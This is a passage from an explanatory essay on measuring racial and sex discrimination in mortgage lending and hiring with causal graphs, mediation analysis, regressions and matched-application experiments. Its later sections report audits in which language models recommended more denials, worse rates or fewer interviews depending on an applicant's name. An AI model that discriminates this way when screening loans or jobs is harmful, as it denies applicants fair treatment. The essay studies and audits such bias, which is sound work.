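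Even the confidential version lacks some of what underwriters see, such as the applicant's cash reserves, time in the current job and ability to document income (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*). A racial gap in reserves would show up in the estimated direct effect, as with the missing incomes at the invented bank.

The credit score is an estimate based on records that contain errors and gaps. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) starts from the concern that scores may contribute to disparities between groups. If scores are less accurate for Black applicants, lenders will find it harder to recognise the good borrowers among them. This harm will not appear as direct discrimination in an analysis of the lender's decisions, because the lender and the analyst use the same inaccurate score.

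### Guessing race from names and addresses

US law generally forbids lenders to ask about race when someone applies for a credit card, a car loan or most other consumer credit. Auditors therefore often estimate each applicant's race from surname and address. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines two sets of census figures:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

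The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the analyst rescales the results so that each person's probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address.

Suppose that 60% of the invented bank's Black applicants and 20% of its white applicants have surnames that are more common among Black Americans. An applicant with such a surname and a good postcode then has a probability of being Black of (0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.80), or 53%. For an applicant with a different surname and an adverse postcode, the probability is 64%. If the analyst classifies everyone above 50% as Black, only applicants with a good postcode and a different surname count as white.

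The approval gap between the two estimated groups is 20.6 points, close to the true 21, but the method does not recover the direct effect. In adverse postcodes, the effect can't be estimated because nobody there is classified as white. In good postcodes, the estimate is between 1.6 and 2.0 points, depending on income, instead of the true 5. Almost half of the people the analyst classified as Black in those postcodes are white.

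Using the probabilities themselves is much better than sorting people into groups. If the analyst measures how approval changes with the probability of being Black among applicants with the same income and postcode, the estimates for the four combinations range from 3.9 to 6.1 points. This method assumes that surnames are unrelated to anything else that affects approval. If surnames also reflect family wealth among people of the same race, the estimate will include some of the effect of wealth.

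Mortgage data have a milder version of this problem, because some applicants don't state their race. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm to infer missing race from applicants' names. When they dropped the loans with inferred race, the racial differences in interest rates became slightly larger, as would be expected if wrong guesses had made them look smaller.

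### The loans that lenders refused

Every applicant gets a decision, but only borrowers can repay or default, so a lender that trains its model on defaults has no outcomes for the people it refused. This makes approval a collider, as in the earlier example about unrecorded savings.

Suppose half of the applicants of each race have savings that the database doesn't record. If everyone got a loan, 5% of those with savings and 15% of those without would default, so the overall rate would be 10% for both races. The officers approve everyone with savings, but only 60% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants without savings. As a result, 8.8% of white borrowers and 6.7% of Black borrowers default. An analyst who has data only on borrowers might conclude that being Black directly lowers the risk of default, when the difference comes from the officers' stricter treatment of Black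 applicants without savings.

Credit modellers use the term "reject inference" for attempts to fill in the missing outcomes, and *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024) treats it as a main topic alongside fairness and explainability. A simple version assigns each refused applicant the default rate of borrowers with the same recorded features. Here that would leave the error unchanged, because the refused applicants differ from the borrowers in something the record omits. A lender can get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them will default.

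Some economists use default rates to test for discrimination, reasoning that a lender that demands more of minority applicants will end up with safer minority borrowers. This test works in the example, where the two groups of applicants are equally risky. In real data, as Bhutta and colleagues point out, average default rates may be a poor guide to applicants near the borderline, the ones a stricter standard excludes.

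### A mortgage gap split in two

Causal analyses of real loan data seem to be scarce. *Towards Fair AI* (De Castro Vieira, Barboza and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on bias in credit models and found none that had put counterfactual fairness into practice. The search covered four databases and ended in October 2024. Over 60% of the empirical studies used the same public dataset of German borrowers, and only two of the 34 papers dealt with mortgages. The review covers a small academic literature and doesn't show what lenders or regulators do privately.

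The later paper, *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026), attempts to fill the gap by applying mediation analysis to 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Black applicants submitted 6,744 of these, and white applicants submitted the rest. The mediators were the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, income and an estimated credit score. The confounders were the average income and minority share of the census tract, an area of about 1,600 households.

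Rajamanickam calculated interventional effects on a random subsample of 30,000 applications and found a total effect of race on denial of 7.9 percentage points. The direct effect was 1.9 points (95% interval 0.1 to 3.6) and the indirect effect was 6.1 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.0). Debt accounted for 2.4 of the indirect points, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and loan-to-value for 0.7. Rajamanickam concludes that about 77% of the disparity reflects structural inequality and that the remaining 1.9 points are a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination.

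Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white ones, a gap of 7.5 points. The abstract gives the total as 7.9 points, which is the model's estimate after adjusting for census tract. This is slightly odd, but the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance, since a subsample with the original proportions would contain only about 2,260 Black applicants.

#### The two proofs

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. Rajamanickam's graph includes several, such as inherited wealth and school quality, that affect both the applicants' finances and the lender's decision. Interventional effects can be calculated if such a cause is in the data, and Rajamanickam claims to have proved that they can be calculated even when it is not.

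The proof relies on the equation

E[Y(b, m) | c] = E[Y | b, m, c].

The left side is the denial rate if every Black applicant in tracts of type c were given finances m. The right side is the denial rate among those who actually have finances m. Rajamanickam justifies the equation by "consistency", the rule that people who have finances m get the decision they would get with finances m. The rule is true, but it applies only to those people. If hidden wealth affects both finances and decisions, applicants with good finances are not typical of all Black applicants in these tracts.

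At the invented bank, unrecorded family wealth made the officers' 5-point penalty look half its actual size in this way. In the New York data, the error could make the estimate too high or too low.

A second proof is meant to show that the interventional direct effect can't exceed the natural one, which is why Rajamanickam calls 1.9 points a lower bound. The proof mainly assumes that worse finances never improve an applicant's chances, but a small example shows that this isn't enough. Half the applicants of each race have heavy debts and an unrecorded history of short jobs, and the other half have light debts and steady jobs. The lender refuses everyone with heavy debts. It approves everyone with light debts and a steady job, and would approve someone with light debts and short jobs only if that person were white.

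No applicant has both light debts and short jobs, so race changes no decisions and the natural direct effect is zero. To calculate the interventional effect, we assign debts at random. A quarter of the applicants then have light debts and short jobs, and race decides the outcome for all of them, so the effect is 25 percentage points. The interventional effect was supposed to be a lower bound on the natural direct effect, but here it is 25 points higher. The formula from the first proof also fails, since comparing Black and white applicants with the same recorded debts gives zero instead of 25.

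#### The columns and the uncertainty

The credit scores are the weakest part of the data. Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rate when the lender made the loan and from the stated reason for denial when it did not. The mediator therefore depends on the outcome it is meant to help explain. If a loan officer refuses a Black applicant because of race and writes "credit history" on the form, the analysis will record a low credit score and treat the refusal as partly justified. If a lender charges a Black borrower extra, the higher rate will also lower the inferred score.

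Rajamanickam describes this as classical measurement error, but classical error is unrelated to the outcome. The estimated scores also differ surprisingly little by race, by an average of 0.18 on a scale of one to five. In the national data that Bhutta and colleagues used, Black applicants scored on average more than 40 points below white applicants.

Treating the census tract as a confounder is also hard to defend. HMDA reports the tract of the property, which for a home buyer is usually the neighbourhood they hope to move to. Like current postcode, it is therefore a mediator if A is race as lived since birth. Rajamanickam acknowledges this possibility and predicts that reclassifying the tract would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct one. A higher indirect effect is plausible, but moving a variable from the confounders to the mediators usually changes the direct effect little.

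The E-value for the direct effect is 1.68, although Rajamanickam suggests that a robust result should have one substantially above 2.0. At the lower end of the interval, race adds only 0.1 percentage points to a denial rate of 9.5%, a ratio of about 1.01, and the E-value falls to about 1.1. Almost any omitted factor related to both race and denial could account for an effect that small, and the analysis omits the applicants' actual credit scores. Using all 89,465 applications would have made the interval about 40% narrower. It is unclear why Rajamanickam didn't do this, since analyzing the subsample took under a minute on a laptop.

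Rajamanickam also reports that SHAP attributes only 0.8 points to race, and says this is lower than 1.9 because SHAP holds the mediators fixed. But a direct effect is also measured with the mediators fixed, so the difference must have another cause.

Most of the gap disappears when we compare applicants with similar debts, incomes and loans, but a difference of roughly 2 points remains. These figures only describe the data. The paper does not establish how much of the remaining difference is discrimination, or even a minimum amount.

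### What economists found with better data

Economists have studied the same question for decades, usually with regressions rather than causal graphs. A regression that compares applicants of different races with the same recorded finances estimates a direct effect, under the same assumptions. The best-known study is *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1992), by Munnell, Browne and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They asked lenders for details that the HMDA data lacked, covering every conventional mortgage application by a Black or Hispanic person in the Boston area in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 applications by white people.

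| Study | Data | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment | Credit information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munnell and colleagues | Boston, 1990 | Denial ratio of 2.7 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | Each applicant's credit history |
| Bartlett and colleagues, refusals | 3.2 million purchase applications, 2009–2015 | 14.1 points | 9.6 points | Typical scores for the census tract |
| Bartlett and colleagues, interest rates | About 1.5 million purchase loans, 2009–2015 | 0.090 points | 0.079 points | Each borrower's score |
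| Bhutta and colleagues | Nearly 9 million applications, 2018–2019 | 9 points | 2 points | Each applicant's score |
| Rajamanickam | New York, 2022 | 7.5 points | 1.9 points | Scores inferred from the lender's decision |

The two Bartlett rows compare Black and Latino applicants with everyone else, and the last two rows compare Black applicants with white ones.

#### Boston in 1990

Munnell and colleagues calculated that minority applicants with the same records as the white applicants would have had a denial rate of 17%, compared with the white applicants' actual rate of 11%, which gives a direct effect of 6 percentage points. The version published in 1996 gives 8 points. According to Bartlett and colleagues, the 1996 figure compares the minority applicants' 28% denial rate with the 20% rate that white applicants with the same records would have had. The 6-point effect is averaged over the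 white applicants' records and the 8-point effect over the minority applicants' records.

Much of the difference between 6 and 8 may come from this choice of reference group, because the penalty depended on the applicant's record. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with flawless records. But more than 80% of all applicants had some flaw, and lenders seemed more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' records. Since minority applicants had weaker records on average, more of them were in the range where race affected the decision.

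Critics objected to omitted variables, errors in the data and the form of the model, and argued that the study ignored racial differences in foreclosures. Browne replied in *Mortgage Lending in Boston?* that race still affected decisions after the analysis accounted for the strongest critics' concerns. The study led many lenders to review their practices and regulators to change how they examined banks. It is good evidence of direct discrimination in one city in 1990, when people made most of the decisions that software now helps to make.

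#### A check that uses race-blind software

Bhutta and colleagues had the confidential HMDA data and the recommendations of automated underwriting software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy most conventional mortgages, run two of the three main systems, and the Federal Housing Administration runs the third. The rules forbid these systems from using race or neighbourhood, so race has no direct effect on their recommendations. If lenders had followed the software exactly, the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants would still have been about 9 percentage points.

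Lenders don't always follow the recommendation. Among applicants with the same recommendation, Black applicants were 4.3 percentage points more likely than white applicants to be refused. Adjusting for credit score, debt, income, loan size, county, month and lender reduced this gap to 2 points. The remaining gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 1 point for Hispanic applicants. Lenders more often refused minority applicants than white applicants despite a favourable recommendation, and more often approved white applicants despite an unfavourable one.

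To find out whether the 2 points were discrimination, Bhutta and colleagues ran a similar regression on the software's recommendations. Since the software can't respond to race, the racial gap should be zero if the data contain everything relevant. Instead, Black applicants were 1.5 points less likely than apparently identical white applicants to get a favourable recommendation. An auditor using only the HMDA columns would have found direct discrimination where there was none. Analysts who have a race-blind model's output should run this check, because it partly tests the assumption that no relevant variables are missing.

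The 2-point estimate already adjusts for the recommendation, which reflects some of the missing information, so we can't subtract 1.5 from 2 and attribute the remaining half point to discrimination. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the check found almost no gap, so the missing factors that the software uses are unlikely to explain why lenders refused them more often.

Bhutta and colleagues argue that stricter lenders give these unrecorded factors more weight. They measured each large lender's strictness by how often it refused white applicants with similar records, and found that stricter lenders also had larger unexplained gaps. The correlation was 0.63 for Black applicants, and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. But discrimination could produce the same pattern. If every lender refused Black applicants a fifth more often than equally risky white applicants, a lender that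 refused 5% of white applicants would have a gap of 1 percentage point, and one that refused 20% would have a gap of 4 points.

Other results support their reading more strongly. Among 48 lenders whose loans they could track, the stricter ones had fewer late payments, even on loans with similar credit scores, debts and down payments. Stricter lenders were therefore probably screening for real risks that HMDA doesn't record, so 2 points probably overstates the average direct effect. This doesn't rule out discrimination by some lenders. At least ten of the 100 largest lenders had unexplained gaps of 4 points or more. The 2025 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Finance*, keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points.

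The study defines discrimination narrowly, as different treatment of applicants with the same risk factors. For refusals that the risk factors did not explain, lenders often said that the application was incomplete or that they could not verify something. Bhutta and colleagues also found that minority borrowers received poorer service. If loan officers give Black applicants less help with paperwork, the state of the file is a mediator that the lender's staff produced, and adjusting for it would hide part of their conduct. The study excludes applications that the customer withdrew or never finished.

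#### Interest rates without credit risk

Bartlett and colleagues avoided the problem of missing risk factors by studying interest rates. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a mortgage, it charges the lender a fee set by a 72-cell grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, and the lender bears almost none of the risk of default. If two borrowers in the same cell and the same month pay different interest rates, the difference should not reflect their credit risk.

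Within cells, Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on purchase loans and 0.036 points more when refinancing. On a $200,000 purchase loan, the difference adds about $158 in interest in the first year. Comparing borrowers with the same lender in the same county reduced the differences to 0.052 and 0.020 points.

These figures are not direct effects of race. Lenders may charge more in neighbourhoods with little competition, or to customers who don't shop around, and either practice could raise rates for minority borrowers without anyone considering race. Bartlett and colleagues count the resulting differences as discrimination too, because they read the court rulings as accepting no business reason except creditworthiness. On that reading, the two grid variables are the only justified features, and every other path from race to the interest rate is what Kilbertus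 and colleagues call unresolved discrimination.

The design also depends on borrowers having chosen similar terms. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as points, for a lower rate, or accept a higher rate in exchange for help with closing costs. Bartlett and colleagues tried to rule out these choices as the cause of the gap by looking at borrowers with little reason to do either, and the gap remained. For 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and colleagues found much smaller unexplained differences, of 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers.

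The 2019 paper reported that online lenders that rely on algorithms, often called fintech lenders, had rate differences about 40% smaller than other lenders and showed no discrimination in refusals. The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), changed the first result. It reports that fintech lenders had similar rate differences to other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller ones only on some government-insured loans. It also lowered the estimated annual cost to minority borrowers from $765 million to a little over $450 million.

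The study by Bhutta and colleagues is more convincing on refusals. It found that unexplained gaps were, if anything, larger at fintech lenders than at other lenders. Bartlett and colleagues had no individual credit scores for refused applicants, so they used the typical scores in each census tract. Black applicants' scores may well be lower than their tract's average, in which case the 9.6-point gap includes the effect of those lower scores. Bartlett and colleagues call their results on refusals preliminary. Their sample also has a refusal rate of almost 50%, while lenders refused 8% of white and 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, so the two studies may not measure the same thing.

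### Experiments, and audits of a single lender

Experiments can measure a direct effect without a complete file. In a 2016 study that Bartlett and colleagues describe, Andrew Hanson and co-authors sent loan officers mortgage enquiries that differed only in the sender's name. The officers were more likely to answer senders with white-sounding names and gave them more information. HMDA data can't show this, because people who never get a reply may never apply. Bhutta and colleagues looked for such discouragement by comparing the number of credit checks with the number of applications, and found no consistent pattern. But their data covered people who already had a mortgage, so they provide little evidence about first-time buyers.

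Testing a model is easier still, because the analyst can give it the same file twice, changing only the stated race. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that Lehigh University researchers did this with commercial language models. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The difference is a direct effect of stated race on those models, and no hidden confounder can explain it. The test doesn't show how the models would treat real applicants whose files don't mention race, or how today's models would behave.

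An audit of one lender's past decisions is also limited by the number of minority applicants. Munnell and colleagues warned that systematic bias is very hard to document at a single institution, because most receive few minority applications. Rajamanickam offers the software from the New York study to community banks and credit unions. That study had about 2,260 Black applicants, and the interval for the direct effect extended almost 2 points either side of the estimate. With 200, it would extend roughly 6 points either side, so a credit union could have a direct effect three times the size of the New York estimate and still get an estimate consistent with zero. A lender of that size would learn more by running matched files through its model and having someone read the refused applications.

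## Applying the method to hiring

A credit union that runs matched files through its model is using a technique from research on hiring. No public dataset covers job applications the way the HMDA data cover mortgages, so researchers have relied mainly on experiments with invented applicants. These experiments measure the direct effect of a name very well, but they don't measure most of the other effects in the hiring graph.

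### From advert to offer

The main stages of hiring form a chain:

advert → application → screening score → interview → offer

The résumé, which lists education, employment dates and job titles, is another variable. It affects whether someone applies, what score they get and how the interview goes. Race or sex can affect the résumé and every stage of the chain.

| Stage | How race or sex can enter | What the employer's records contain |
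|---|---|---|
| Advert | A website shows it to fewer women, or its wording puts them off | Nothing about people who never saw it |
| Application | Black workers expect a refusal, or never hear of the job because staff recommend their friends | Only the people who applied |
| Screening score | Software reads the name, or gives weight to features that race or sex affects | The score and usually the résumé |
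| Interview | The interviewer sees and hears the applicant | Notes and ratings written by the interviewer |
| Offer | A manager chooses between the finalists | The choice, but rarely the reasons |

Each stage also removes people, so the data from any stage describe only those who got through the earlier ones. Suppose a job would suit 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group have a practical skill that no form records. The advert's wording discourages most of the women who lack the skill from applying. The interviewers can recognise the skill, and they lower every woman's chance of an offer by 10 percentage points.

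| | Skilled men | Other men | Skilled women | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to the job | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Apply | 500 | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of an offer | 60% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Offers | 300 | 100 | 250 | 10 |

Among the applicants, 43% of the women and 40% of the men get offers. An analyst who has only the applications would conclude that the interviewers slightly favour women. But sex and skill both affect who applies, so application is a collider, and looking only at applicants links sex to skill. Among them, 83% of the women have the skill, compared with 50% of the men. If the file recorded the skill, comparing equally skilled men and women would give the correct penalty of 10 percentage points against women.

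Data on hires alone are even more misleading. Among hires, 96% of the women and 75% of the men have the skill, so the women will probably perform better, just as Black borrowers defaulted less often in the earlier example of stricter loan officers.

Among all 2,000 people, 40% of the men and 26% of the women get offers. Rewriting the advert so that everyone applies would cut this 14-point gap to 10, and ending the interviewers' penalty would cut it to 8. Separately, the two changes would reduce the gap by 4 and 6 points, but together they would eliminate it, because women who never apply can't benefit from a fairer interview. The 400 women who stayed away aren't in the firm's own records, so the firm would need an outside figure, such as the number of qualified women in the area.

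### Education, employment gaps and job titles

Employers usually want to treat education and work history as justified features because both help predict who will do the job well. But schools and previous employers decided part of what a résumé contains, so even a feature that predicts well can reflect their discrimination.

Suppose half of the men and half of the women in an industry are strong candidates. Their previous employers promoted to manager all of the strong men, 40% of the other men, 60% of the strong women and none of the other women. Among applicants whose last title was "manager", 71% of the men and all of the women are strong. Among the rest, none of the men are strong, but 29% of the women are.

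If there are equal numbers of men and women, a model that uses only the title will predict an 80% chance of being strong for managers and a 20% chance for everyone else. These predictions are accurate for each title, but they average 62% for men and 38% for women, even though the two groups are equally able. The whole 24-point gap passes through the title, so labelling the title "justified" would mean accepting all of it.

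Including each applicant's sex as an input would close the gap in this example, because the model would learn that the same title indicates more ability on a woman's résumé. But Title VII forbids employers to adjust the results of employment tests by sex. Testing ability directly would be a better solution, and applicants who sued for disparate impact could cite such a test as the less harmful alternative.

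Employment gaps are harder to label because they have many causes. A year out of work may mean that someone's skills are out of date, or that they were raising a child or having treatment for cancer. One plaintiff in a lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, alleges that such tools can use medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery as signs of illness. In June 2026, a judge allowed her to pursue this claim, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. HR Dive reports that the plaintiffs also list interruptions in employment among the data that correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma. The same column therefore lies on paths from both disability and sex, and an employer that can defend its use on one path may not be able to defend it on the other.

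The analyst also can't label each variable independently. Suppose an employer accepts job titles but not education, although education affects both titles and hiring. Education is then a recanting witness, like postcode in the earlier loan example, and the analyst can't calculate the effect along the accepted paths. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* avoids this problem with the rule that an analyst who accepts a variable must also accept each of its direct causes that the protected attribute affects.

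### Sending invented applicants to real employers

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers matched applications under different names and compare the replies. The researchers assign the names at random and decide who applies, so neither confounders nor the advert can distort the comparison. The experiment therefore tests one arrow, from the signal of race or sex to the employer's first response.

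In the early 2000s, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. The callback rate was about 50% higher for white-sounding names than for Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 companies, applying for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They also varied signals of sex, age, sexual orientation and political leaning.

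The companies contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black applicants' average rate. A graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered it by 0.6 points. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average.

The gaps varied widely between companies. The standard deviation of the racial gap across companies was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. For sex, the standard deviation was 2.7 points, and the average gap was zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

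Racial gaps were much smaller at companies where the calls came from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that the organisation of hiring matters. The gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website. Kline and colleagues infer that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies. This inference is reasonable for the effect of names but reveals little about proxies, because a program that never reads the name will treat both applications in a pair alike, however it uses postcodes or job titles.

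#### Heckman's critique

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued in 1993 that matched applications can produce a misleading gap in callbacks even if employers think equally well of both groups on average. Suppose a job requires an ability of 70, and a résumé suggests an ability of 60. The employer believes that the standard deviation of ability is 10 among white applicants with this résumé and 5 among Black applicants with it. If ability follows a bell curve, the white applicant has a 16% chance of reaching 70 and the Black applicant a 2% chance. An employer willing to call anyone with at least a 10% chance would call only the white applicant.

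If the researchers write a better résumé, one that suggests an ability of 80, the chances become 84% for the white applicant and 98% for the Black applicant. A cautious employer who requires a chance of at least 90% would then call only the Black applicant. The direction of the gap therefore depends on how good the invented résumés are.

David Neumark proposed a solution in 2012. Researchers vary the quality of the résumés, measure how strongly employers respond to quality in each group, and use this to estimate how much employers think ability varies within that group. The method assumes that at least some of the qualifications have the same value for both groups. When Neumark applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants remained.

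Legally, too, an employer who assumes that ability varies less among Black applicants is still treating people differently because of race, and Kline and colleagues set out to measure disparate treatment "however motivated". Heckman's argument is a good reason not to read the gap as a measure of prejudice, and not to expect the same gap for better and worse résumés, but it does not remove the arrow from the name to the decision.

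Heckman later objected separately that the average employer may matter less than the employers workers actually deal with, since workers can avoid the ones that discriminate. The concentration that Kline and colleagues found makes this more plausible, but only if applicants can tell which companies to avoid, and a rejected applicant rarely sees how the company treated anyone else.

#### Names and class

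Distinctively Black names are more common among people from poorer families, so an employer might be reacting to class rather than race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this by comparing the callback rate for each first name with the average education of mothers who chose it, and found little relationship. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but they had only a few dozen names. Even if class were the whole explanation, most of the people losing callbacks because of these names would be Black, which could support a claim of disparate impact.

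#### What matched applications leave out

Because the two résumés in a pair are equivalent, the indirect effect is zero by design. A company could reject everyone with an employment gap, or everyone from certain postcodes, and the experiment would not detect a problem. The experiments also usually stop at first contact, before any interview or offer.

People with equivalent résumés may not be equally qualified, either. Phenomenal World argues that if Black workers are less able to turn their qualities into an impressive résumé, it is unclear what we learn by comparing a white Greg and a Black Jamal with the same résumé. In the job-title example, a woman who became a manager had to meet a higher standard than a man with the same title, so an employer who treats their résumés alike will underrate her, and the experiment will show no direct effect.

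### Changing the name in front of a language model

A conventional screening model has a fixed list of inputs, and the employer can leave out the applicant's name. A language model reads the whole résumé, so the name can affect the result unless someone removes it first. Researchers can run the same test as Kline and colleagues on a language model without sending applications to any employer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs, they created four pairs of candidates who differed only in their names. The models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race and twice as many for sex. The table gives the results for five of the models, in percentage points.

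| Model | Racial gap | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring white names | 1.92, favouring men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favouring Black names | 0.18, favouring women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, favouring Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

None of the 13 newer models clearly favoured white names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, and the largest in favour of women was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. Some of the smallest gaps, including Gemini's on race and Gemma's on sex, could be due to chance, given how many models Gao and colleagues tested.

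They conclude that the direction of the bias reversed between generations of models, and suggest that later training to make models behave well caused this. The newer models do differ from GPT-3.5-turbo, but that was the only model from 2023, so it's hard to say how typical it was. They also say that its racial gap was larger than the human one, which they give as 1.6 points. The main estimate by Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, so the model's gap and the human gap were about the same size.

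The name changed the answer more often than the average gap suggests. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. It favored the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 of these and the white-named candidate in roughly 1,460. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs. Some of these differences may be due to the particular names rather than race. Researchers could check this by also swapping one white name for another.

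#### Conflicting results

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises two other experiments that found bias against Black applicants. In a 2024 study, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used models that turn text into numbers and retrieve the résumés closest to a job description. The models favoured White names in 85% of comparisons, and Black men fared worst. In 2025, An and co-authors had leading language models score more than 360,000 résumés. The models gave lower scores to Black men but higher scores to Black women.

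These results are less contradictory than they look. The 85% figure is how often white names were favored, not by how much, so it can't be compared with a gap of 2 percentage points. Retrieving similar text is also a different task from deciding whom to interview, and a model may not have been trained to treat names fairly when retrieving text. The opposite results for Black men and Black women could partly cancel out in a study that reports one average for race.

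A model's bias can also depend on the prompt. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that models which seemed unbiased in simple tests favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. A result from a simple prompt may therefore not apply to a commercial product built on the same model.

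The stage at which researchers change the name also matters. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, to study systems in which a language model first summarises the résumé. In such a system, the name can affect the wording of the summary, and the summary can affect the decision. An auditor who changes the name only after the summary is written would miss this path.

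A biased score can influence the people who read it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 participants screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was only moderately biased. A human reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against a direct effect in the score.

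#### Following the effect through the model's reasoning

*Thought Branches* (2025) tried to trace how a name changes a decision by treating the sentences in a model's written reasoning as mediators. It compared the reasoning about Black women and white men with the same résumé applying for the same IT job. The sentences fell into 16 groups. One common type of sentence that counted against candidates described them as overqualified. On average across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, although the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight.

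The percentage comes from a regression, not from changing the sentences, so it has the weakness described earlier for family wealth: something else inside the model might produce both the sentence and the decision. How much of the effect counts as direct also depends on the graph. Most of it is indirect if the reasoning is a mediator, but all of it is direct if the résumé is the only mediator, because the résumés were identical. The second description is the relevant one for an applicant rejected as "overqualified" because of her name.

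### Why proxies still need a graph

As with the mortgage files, anyone who can run the model can measure the direct effect of a name. Measuring the effect of proxies is harder because it also requires facts about the applicants.

Suppose a model takes 10 points off any résumé with a year out of work. An auditor can discover this by editing résumés. If 30% of the female applicants and 10% of the male ones have such a gap, the penalty adds 2 points to the difference between their average scores. But the auditor can't use the model to find those two percentages or the reason they differ. If women take more time out to look after children, the 2 points are an indirect effect of sex. If the female applicants are younger and young people change jobs more often, some of the 2 points are spurious. The auditor needs data on the applicants and a causal graph to distinguish the indirect effect from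 the spurious one.

Editing a proxy is also less clear-cut than changing a name. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, on his résumé. An auditor could replace it with another college and see whether the score changes. But a change could reflect either the race and sex that Morehouse reveals or what the model has learned about the education there, and the result would depend on which college the auditor considered equivalent.

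*PopResume* (2026) applies the standard fairness model to résumé screening by language models, including some that can read images, and divides the effect of the protected attribute into direct and indirect parts. It uses résumés intended to represent the population instead of matched pairs. This matters because an indirect effect can appear only if the groups differ in education and experience.

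*LIBERTy* (2026) avoids uncertainty about the causal graph by using invented applicants. In its graph for CV screening, sex affects an applicant's assessment only through features such as education and work experience. A language model helps write personal statements to match. Because the true effects are known, the data are useful for testing methods of explaining a model's decisions. They are not evidence about real applicants, since the graph assumes that sex has no direct effect.

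### Mobley v. Workday

Courts and regulators have so far relied on simpler comparisons. In the most important American case, Mobley, a disabled Black man over 40, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340, the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff and so may repeat old biases. Workday denies this. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact to proceed.

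In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective claim under the federal age discrimination law, and more than 15,000 have joined. She later held that this law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate impact claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions on behalf of other applicants.

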